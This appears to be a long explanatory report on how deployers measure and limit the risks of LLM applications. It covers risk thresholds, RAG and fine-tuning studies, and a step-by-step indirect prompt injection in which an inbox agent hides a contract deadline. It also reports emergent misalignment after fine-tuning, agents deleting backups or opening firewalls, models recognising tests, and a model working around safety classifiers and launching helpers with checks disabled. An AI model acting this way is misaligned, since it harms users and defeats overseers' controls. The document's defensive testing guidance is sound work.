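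Multiplying these numbers by the failure rates on OpenAI's safety tests would also be wrong. Its updated model behaved as desired in 91% of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause failures. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would greatly overstate the harm if most real conversations are easier. But if only one in 1,000 of those people got a bad answer, that would still be 1,200 people a week. Clinicians would also disagree about some of the failures, since those who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

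### Deciding what is acceptable

A team can decide how much of this risk to accept by setting a fixed threshold before testing begins. If the illustrative product is allowed at most 10 failures a month, no more than 1 in 2,000 of its risky conversations can fail, and about 6,000 tests without a failure would support launching it. A limit set in advance is harder to relax when a launch date is close. It should cover total failures as well as the rate, because if traffic doubles while the rate stays at 1 in 2,000, the product will harm twice as many people.

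A much smaller test can be enough to fail a product. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. If a dozen independent accounts all fail, the 95% lower bound on the failure rate is 78%, which is above any sensible threshold. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably finished by then, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Testing more accounts would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether the tests matched real use. Either way, parents would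 want to know that alerts can be inactive for the first few hours.

A fixed threshold gives a deployer no reason to make cheap improvements once it has met the limit. The British safety law principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" does provide a reason. A deployer that follows it keeps adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. In the reviewer example, if each failure costs $150, the $20,000 reviewer prevents $12,600 of harm. The reviewer would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but $20,000 is not grossly more than $12,600, so the principle probably favours hiring the reviewer. It also rules out omitting a helpline number from the system prompt on the grounds that failures are already rare. Its weakness is that a very dangerous product could pass because every available fix is expensive.

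Deployers can also compare the product with the human service it replaces. If a shop's staff approve 3% of bad refund claims and its assistant approves 2%, the assistant seems to reduce losses. The comparison is fair only if both handle the same claims and their mistakes cost similar amounts. Human errors also tend to vary between employees, whereas every copy of the assistant has the same weaknesses. Customers who find a story that gets bad claims approved can share it online, and the assistant's failure rate may then rise above 2%. In mental health the alternative is harder to define, because some users would otherwise have called a crisis line and others would have talked to nobody.

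No single test is enough for a product that could do serious harm. The deployer should set a fixed limit on the worst outcomes, then reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The human comparison is most useful for deciding whether to offer the product. A product that does better than an overstretched service may be worth launching, but its deployer should still prevent the failures it easily can.

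### When the model may be enough

Some products may need very little testing or monitoring and few guardrails. Suppose a tool suggests titles for blog posts, 10,000 times a month. If 1% of its suggestions are bad and each wastes ten cents' worth of a writer's time, the loss is $10 a month. The writer sees every title before publication, and the tool has no private data and cannot take any action. Paying for 30,000 tests or a full-time reviewer would not be worth the money, and a well-aligned model with a short system prompt is probably adequate.

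The objection is right about products like this one, but a deployer should judge the stakes by what users can do with a product as well as by its purpose. Someone with an eating disorder could ask a recipe assistant, which seems just as harmless, for the smallest number of calories they can live on. If 0.05% of the assistant's messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, as in ChatGPT, then 200,000 messages a month would include 100 of them. The real number would probably be much lower, because people confide more readily in a general chatbot, but it may not be zero. Adding a helpline number and a way to report bad answers costs almost nothing. The deployer should also redo the calculation whenever the product gains a new ability. For example, if the title tool starts publishing posts by itself, a bad suggestion will cost more than ten cents.

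## Which failures appear only once a model is built into an application?

Deployers rarely use a model as the provider supplies it. They give it documents to answer from, train it further on their own data, or connect it to tools that send email and update records. The provider tests the model before these changes, so its tests can't catch every failure the changes cause.

### Documents in the prompt

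When a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about returns, the application usually searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and pastes the best ones into the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), supplies current facts and makes the model less likely to invent them. It might also seem to make answers safer, since a model working from vetted documents has less room to go wrong.

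*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered the questions with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it went from failing in seven of the 16 risk categories to failing in all of them.

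Wikipedia does contain some dangerous material, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a document that the judges considered unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the others. Because the safe sets were so much more common, they contributed most of the total:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

About 82% of the model's unsafe answers therefore came after harmless documents. When An and colleagues read a sample of these answers, they found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. For example, one answer turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping a pursuit. In other cases the model added dangerous details from its training, although it had been instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't prepare models well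 for requests to summarise sources. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the instructions changed along with the documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated some of the possible causes by asking five small, newer open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions with no documents and 41.3% with documents that included the answer. Ministral-3-8B went from 26.0% to 90.7%.

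On-topic documents without the answer had much less effect. Three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below it, Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen-2.5-7B's rose clearly. Random documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the information. A model that declines for that reason may well answer once someone adds a document that contains it.

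Harmless documents therefore seem to be a danger only for particular models, while documents that contain a harmful answer seem to be a danger for models in general. A shop that only has kettle manuals in its collection probably faces little risk from either. A chemicals supplier faces more, because its data sheets list which substances must never be mixed.

Retrieval can also change which of two models is safer. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when given relevant ones.

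Better training can reduce this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time with safe documents and 6.8% with unsafe ones, while GPT-4o did so 11.4% and 38.3% of the time. Those models are now old, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is uncertain.

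### Further training by the deployer

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples, such as thousands of past support chats, so that it picks up a shop's tone and procedures. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the example answers more likely. The effects of the provider's alignment training are stored in the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve them.

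In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. On 330 harmful requests, the share of answers that received the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after it. Adding between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the training data reduced the rate, but only to 20–22%.

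Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on up to five kinds of harmless data. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused harmful requests less often than the originals. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Code data lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B, so a deployer can't assume that data safe for one model will be safe for another.

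The company behind that study, Lexsi Labs, offers software for repairing this kind of damage, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Other studies found mixed results. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large changes in both directions. Models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe.

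*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes the closest case to a shop's assistant: models fine-tuned on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. Their rate of strong refusals on a test of adversarial prompts fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the training messages contained personal data, and some of the harmful answers then leaked such data. A company that wants its assistant to sound like its best support staff would naturally start with messages like these.

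General safety tests can miss harm that fine-tuning causes in a specific application. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and it still refused 87.5% of generally harmful requests, down from 91.5%. In fair-lending tests, however, the share of responses that used protected characteristics such as sex or religion as justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repairs, the general refusal rate was 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of the fair-lending responses still showed the bias.

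Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and it asserted that AI should enslave humans. Misaligned answers made up 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

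Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Affected models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so they could score well on a standard refusal test. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

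Few companies would train a model on sabotaged code, but training on bad advice can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data and asked questions outside their training field. A retailer might conceivably cause the same problem by training a model on chats in which its staff talked customers out of refunds they were owed, though none of these experiments tested that.

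It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The paper also points out that the original 20% rate came from eight hand-picked questions, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on a model with 32 billion weights. The newer study covers more models and is better evidence. However, it counts misalignment as avoided when there was no statistically significant difference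 from a model trained on secure code, so a small effect could remain.

Measurements of misalignment are rough. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless preference data, some about aesthetics and some scatological. The usual method classified 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, about as many as in some studies that used malicious data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Deployers should treat any single percentage as a warning to investigate.

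Providers may be able to make a model's alignment harder to undo, but they can't promise that it will survive changes others make later. A shop that mainly wants a certain tone can often set it in the system prompt and avoid the risk of weakening alignment through fine-tuning. If the shop does fine-tune, it has in effect made a new model, and the provider's test results no longer apply.

### Instructions hidden in an email

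Tools let outsiders put text in front of the model, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. An attack on an assistant that manages someone's inbox could go like this:

1. The user asks whether any urgent email has arrived.
2. The model requests the mail tool, and the application fetches the latest messages. One looks like marketing but contains instructions that an attacker wrote for the model.
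3. The application adds the messages to the prompt. The model now receives the system prompt, the user's question and the attacker's text in a single sequence. Labels show where each part came from, but the model has only learned to give them different weight. Nothing forces it to ignore commands in an email.
4. The model obeys the attacker and asks the mail tool to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The assistant has permission to do this, so the application carries out the request.
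5. The model writes a tidy summary that leaves out the deadline. The user sees nothing suspicious and misses it.

The attacker needs only the victim's email address and never has to break into the account.

This scenario was one of 41 in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping or banking were more vulnerable (4.8%)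 than agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

These figures leave out harmful actions that the agent did not hide, though a company still loses money if its agent pays a criminal and then reports it honestly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions, such as concealment, in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The same arithmetic suggests that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

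In other ways, the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. But they could insert only one piece of text and could not adapt to the agent's reply in a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The rates also include practice attempts; participants submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

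Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate as participants made more attempts, and even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers replayed them on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the best attacks exploit something common to how all these models follow instructions.

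Training reduces the problem. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 at one-seventeenth the rate they did against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and general ability explained little of the variation between models. Newer models such as Fable 5.1 do better still on this kind of test. But training has not eliminated the problem, and is unlikely to while trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel. The damage from attacks that still succeed depends on what the agent has permission to do.

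### Permission to do too much

An agent can also do serious harm with no attacker involved. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to change a delivery address. The assistant writes a database command to update it but leaves out the condition that limits the change to that customer. The command runs and gives all 200,000 customers the same address.

No content filter would flag a command that contains only a street name and a postcode. The syntax is valid, and the assistant has permission to change addresses. The same text from a chatbot without tools would have had no effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, make the same point about agents that can write to a database, and list excessive privileges among the typical weaknesses of agents with tools.

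*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of a subtler mistake. An agent has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full, and it finds a backup volume at 95%. The volume contains a folder called "active". The agent takes "active" to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes everything in the folder, which holds the only current copies from which the company could restore its data. The command is correct and authorised, and a rule that checks commands against a list of allowed patterns would let it through. The audit log would record the deletion only after the data was gone.

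In another example from the same source, an agent tries to fix a connection timeout by opening a database to the entire internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall, and software that checks only this permission cannot detect that the change is far out of proportion to the fault.

A better model would make such mistakes less often. The permissions determine how much damage each one does. Suppose the shop handles 5,000 address changes a month, and one in 10,000 goes wrong in the way described. On average, the shop can then expect:

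5,000 × 1/10,000 × 200,000 = 100,000 wrong addresses a month

Training that halved the model's error rate would reduce the expected number of affected records from 100,000 to 50,000. The shop could instead replace the general database tool with one that accepts only a new address and takes the customer's identity from the login system. Each mistake would then affect one record, and the expected number would fall to 0.5 with no change to the model.

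Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can achieve. An inbox assistant with read-only access could not mark the contract message as read, but an injected instruction might still cause it to omit the message from its summary.

But narrow permissions can make an agent less useful. An agent that may not delete anything can't free up disk space. The deployer can often find a rule between these extremes, such as allowing the agent to delete a backup only if a newer, working copy exists elsewhere. Ordinary software can check that rule without interpreting the word "active".

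### A polite answer from an old policy

An assistant's answer can look correct and still cause harm. If a retailer's assistant still follows an old 60-day returns policy, the retailer may pay refunds it doesn't owe, and its customers can lose money too. Suppose the retailer posts a new 30-day limit on its website but leaves the old policy PDF in the assistant's document collection. Ten days after buying an $80 kettle, a customer asks the assistant how long she has to return it, and it tells her 60 days. She waits for a replacement to arrive and sends the kettle back on day 45. The returns desk refuses it, and she loses $80 because she relied on the assistant's answer.

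A safety filter would pass the answer, and so would a check that compares answers with their source documents, because the answer matches the PDF. That check would have rejected the correct figure of 30 days if the model had guessed it.

Everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer for as long as the PDF stays in the collection. If 2,000 customers a month ask about returns, and 3% of them try to return something between day 31 and day 60, the shop turns away 60 people a month. At $80 each, those customers lose a total of $4,800. Their complaints arrive weeks after the conversations, when staff may no longer connect them with the assistant.

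Better training can't fix this failure if the model sees only the old policy, since nothing in the text shows that the rule has changed. It can help a little if the search returns both versions with their dates, because a more capable model is more likely to notice the conflict and use the newer one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend checking whether documents are up to date. A shop can go further and have its website and assistant read the returns window from the same record, so that nobody can update one and forget the other.

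## How does a deployer test its own application?

A retailer can catch an outdated returns policy before launch by asking its assistant a few dozen questions about returns and checking the answers against the policy now in force. This is a small example of application-level evaluation, or testing the finished product. The full procedure has six steps:

1. List the harms the application could cause, and decide how many failures of each kind are tolerable.
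2. Write test cases from real tasks and users.
3. Run them through the complete application.
4. Grade the results.
5. Compare the failure rates with the limits from step 1.
6. Repeat after every change of model, prompt, data or tools.

Singapore has published unusually practical guidance on testing AI applications. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, tests its chatbots. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers voluntary guidelines in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The guidelines draw on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which outside firms tested the applications of 17 deployers, including banks, hospitals and an airport. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes what those deployers learned.

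### Listing the harms

Goh and colleagues recommend starting with a general catalogue of AI risks and working out which matter for the product. A maker of aerospace parts may not care about hateful content, but an incorrect technical figure could be dangerous. The priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff should all review the list, because each group will notice harms that the others miss.

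The list also has to be short enough to use. Goh and colleagues advise deployers to focus on concrete, present-day harms, to base definitions on existing law where possible, and to split a category only if its parts need different remedies. GovTech's own list has three categories: undesirable content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm; legal, financial or medical advice, which people may trust too much when it comes from a government chatbot; and political content, which could make the civil service look partisan. Teams skip the tests that don't apply, so a chatbot that teaches biology would not be tested for medical advice.

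GovTech's list would miss most of what can go wrong with a refund assistant. A retailer should test first for refunds that aren't owed, refunds wrongly refused, incorrect statements of policy, and leaks of other customers' orders. Deployers in the pilot had similar priorities and worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, ahead of harmful content.

### Writing the test cases

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 pilot projects. A retailer's best source is its past support chats, with personal details removed. Each test case needs a customer's message, the records the assistant would see, and the correct outcome. Cases on either side of a rule's cutoff are especially useful. If the returns window is 30 days, the assistant should accept an unwanted kettle on day 29 and decline it on day 31.

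Goh and colleagues recommend that each adversarial prompt target one risk, so that a failure is easy to interpret, and that it make the user's intent clear. "How to beat someone", for example, is ambiguous because it could be a question about chess. Prompts should also match how local people write. GovTech includes prompts in Singlish, a colloquial English that mixes in Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil.

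The agency tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts, then used attack templates to turn these into 33,600 harder ones. Each basic prompt has 21 variations, so the larger set provides much less evidence than 33,600 independent tests would.

A deployer also needs to include legitimate requests in the test. GovTech's safety score is the share of adversarial prompts that get a safe response, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. Changi Airport, whose visitor chatbot was tested in the pilot, also measured false refusals, which are requests the chatbot declined even though they were within its remit.

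IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, if 50 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 6%. Fifty prompts are enough to expose an outdated policy, which produces a wrong answer nearly every time, but far too few to find a rare fault.

### Running the whole application

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises testers to use the application as users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. They should also isolate it from live systems. A refund assistant, for example, would connect to a copy of the payment system that records refunds without sending money.

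The tester then has to check the payment record as well as the reply. The assistant might promise a refund and never request it, or refund the wrong amount but report the right one. Singapore AISI recommends measuring whether an agent's account of its actions matches what it did. When a task can be completed in several valid ways, it prefers checking the final result to requiring an exact sequence of steps. Because the same message can produce different replies, the tester should also run important cases several times.

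Testing individual components can then show why the application failed. In the pilot, Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. The testing firm SoftServe compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's version, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the guideline recommended. If the extracted facts are wrong, the model misread the report, and if only the recommendation is wrong, the fault came later. Ordinary scripts could do both checks.

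Component tests are useful even when the final answer is correct. IMDA points out that an application can answer correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. If the model's answer about the returns window came from its training data rather than those documents, it may be wrong after the next policy change.

### Grading the answers

Ordinary software can check whether a refund was $40 or $400. Judging whether a reply was misleading takes a person or another language model. People are usually more reliable but too slow to grade thousands of answers, so most testers in the pilot had a language model grade the answers and people check its work.

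Goh and colleagues found that a language model was the most effective way to recognise refusals across their two chatbots, which declined requests in different ways. They treat refusal as a practical stand-in for safety. Their example is a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to avoid conversations about self-harm because of liability, even if its replies would be safe and empathetic. Refusal alone is a poor standard in this case, because a blunt "I can only help with orders" would pass. The grader should also check that the chatbot directs the user to a crisis line.

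An automated grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it correctly passes. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of an application's answers. The flagged share combines real failures and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

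Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%

The application's real failure rate is therefore about a third of the raw figure. In 10,000 answers, the grader would catch 102 of about 114 real failures. It would also flag 2% of the 9,886 acceptable answers, or 198, so about two-thirds of the 300 flags would be false alarms.

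Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about both the grader and the test results. The deployer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded.

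That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If people approve 200 answers and the grader flags four of them, its estimated specificity is 98%, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 90%, the corrected failure rate could then range from zero to 2.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the denominator approaches zero.

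A deployer with few failures can often get a better estimate by having people read every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 300 answers and confirm 102 failures. Dividing 102 by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimated total of about 113 failures. The false-alarm rate no longer matters because the readers have removed the false alarms. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the calibration set needs examples of real failures. The deployer can write some bad answers to add to the set, but invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

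The deployer should also recalibrate the grader after changing models. The grader's old error rates may not hold for the new model's answers if the new model's mistakes are more fluent or better hidden.

### Passing, failing and testing again

IMDA tells deployers to set their thresholds before testing. Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government agencies, requires 95% of responses to be safe by default. On its full set of 1,600 prompts, an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. GovTech reasons that most users won't attempt sophisticated attacks and that no application can resist them all. The threshold is defensible only because Litmus also requires investigation of any single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful medical advice, whatever the overall score.

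Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the application with its previous version, similar products or human performance. Testers of a Malaysian customer service chatbot in the pilot found it difficult to interpret an attack success rate without a baseline, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

IMDA allows deployers to relax a threshold after testing if they document the evidence, for example that another safeguard will catch the failures. This is reasonable if someone outside the team approves the change.

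IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt or connected tools. A newer model can do worse than the one it replaces, so a provider's upgrade counts as a significant change. A smaller selection of tests is enough for routine reviews. When the retailer shortens its returns window, it must also update the expected answers, or the assistant will pass the test by quoting the old policy.

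There is little direct evidence of how much safer this testing makes a product. Goh and colleagues report that testing revealed risks early enough for developers to address them before release, but they publish no scores from before or after the fixes. The pilot's organisers deliberately did not ask for test results. Both accounts make a good case that testing finds faults, but neither measures how many harms it prevented after release.

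### What other people's tests can replace

A provider's system card can help a retailer choose a model and spare it some testing. For instance, the retailer doesn't need to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and wouldn't have the expertise to. IMDA treats the provider's results as evidence of how likely a risk is, but warns that fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards.

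Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can cover harms that many products share. IMDA suggests AILuminate for socially harmful or illegal content in a Western context. IMDA lists no benchmark for data leakage or biased decisions, because those depend on what data an application holds and what decisions it makes. Public benchmarks also don't cover details specific to one business, such as a shop's returns policy.

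Many benchmarks also leave out the parts that a deployer adds. Goh and colleagues note that one test omits filters, even though its creators consider them important, and that a popular one uses multiple-choice questions, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. Testers of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp, began with 400 samples from two public sets of prompt injections. They then used 386 prompts that people had written for CheckMate, with tricks such as doctored content. IMDA calls these custom tests essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

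A deployer's tests can't replace the provider's either. Goh and colleagues worry that their framework could shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that build the models, and say they intend it only to complement those companies' work.

### Small samples and invented users

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. Catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the pilot's report puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats that figure, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Few deployers can run 92,000 tests for every risk, so they should concentrate their tests on the most serious harms and use the application's design, such as a cap on refunds, to limit the harm from failures that testing can't rule out.

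Invented users are another weakness of testing. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT Health under fire after study finds major failures in emergency detection* describes a study that tested OpenAI's health feature on 60 simulated patients. Three doctors had first agreed how urgent each case was. In one case, a woman was struggling to breathe, and 84% of responses directed her to a future appointment, according to RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature*. OpenAI replied that the research may not fully represent real-world use.

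OpenAI has a point about frequency, since 60 invented patients can't show how often real ones get bad advice. But invented cases let researchers change one detail at a time. The same study found that ChatGPT Health was more likely to play down symptoms when a friend in the scenario said they weren't serious, a weakness that would be hard to isolate in real conversations. Deployers should use invented cases to find faults and real conversations to estimate how common they are. Singapore AISI recommends comparing synthetic test data with real user logs. A new product has no logs, but a limited release to early users can supply some.

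### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave more carefully if it can tell it is being tested. A test of a refund assistant can contain many clues, such as a customer called Test User, an empty order history, or a payment tool that always returns the same message instantly. If the model is more careful because of these clues, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

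A deployer's test works best when it resembles real use as closely as possible. It helps to reproduce the application's tools and memory faithfully, as Singapore AISI advises, and to build test cases from real conversations. A deployer can also run the same refund claim twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic records. The deployer should distrust the artificial version if the results differ, but even if they match, the model may have recognised both as tests.

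Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less for some failures than for others. A model that has only an outdated returns policy will quote it either way. Recognition matters more for failures that depend on the model's choices, such as following a malicious instruction or failing to admit a mistake. For those, a deployer shouldn't rely on a good test score alone, and should also limit the assistant's permissions and check its behaviour after launch.

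### Testing on a small budget

Many pilot projects needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. At $80 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $4,000 to $8,000, which could easily be more than a small shop's assistant saves. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval says cost and complexity are a particular problem for organisations without deep expertise in language models or large security budgets.

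Free software reduces the cost somewhat. Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from AI Verify Foundation, runs benchmarks and adversarial tests. The pilot's successor connects deployers with specialist testers, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as ongoing. A shop that uses either one still has to work out what its own returns policy requires.

Singapore AISI advises organisations with limited resources to start with a small, focused sample. A shop owner could take 50 real refund requests, write down the correct outcome for each, and compare them with the assistant's decisions in an afternoon. If that is too much work, the owner can have the assistant draft refunds for a person to approve. This saves less than full automation, but the shop doesn't have to rely on an untested assistant to issue refunds.

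## What do guardrails catch, and what do they cost?

A shop can put several guardrails around its assistant, such as having a person approve each refund. Others use software to examine the conversation, the model's internal activity or the actions it requests. Guardrails stop some of the harm that training doesn't prevent, but most also hinder honest customers.

### Where each kind acts

| Guardrail | What it examines or limits | Who can add it |
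|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Messages from users and text that tools bring back | Deployer or provider |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | Provider, or a deployer that runs an open model |
| Output classifier | The reply, before the user sees it | Deployer or provider |
| Tool-call check | Each action the model requests | Whoever runs the tools, usually the deployer |
| Human approval | Actions that are costly or hard to reverse | Deployer |
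| Fixed limit | Permissions, amounts and number of attempts | Deployer |

A classifier is usually a small language model that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "acceptable". A deployer can build one, buy one or use a free one such as Llama Guard.

A probe is a small program that detects patterns in the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A deployer that uses a closed model through an API receives only text, so it can't add a probe. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards combine a probe with a classifier, which is a separate language model. According to Anthropic, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the classifier. Whether a conversation is blocked depends on the output of both. The classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, therefore runs on only part of the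 traffic.

Tool-call checks and fixed limits can often be ordinary software. For example, a payment service can compare a refund with the order record and reject anything above $200. The agent must not be able to switch such checks off, so the refund cap belongs in the payment service, where the assistant can't change it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

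Human approval is the most flexible guardrail and usually the slowest. If a shop gets 3,000 refund requests a month and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 100 hours. Reviewing only the 5% above $100 takes five hours. A reviewer who approves 299 out of 300 requests may also stop reading them closely, which is another reason to send people only the requests where a mistake would matter.

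### Fable 5.1 with and without its safeguards

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports how often indirect prompt injection succeeded with and without extra safeguards. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which combines those probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

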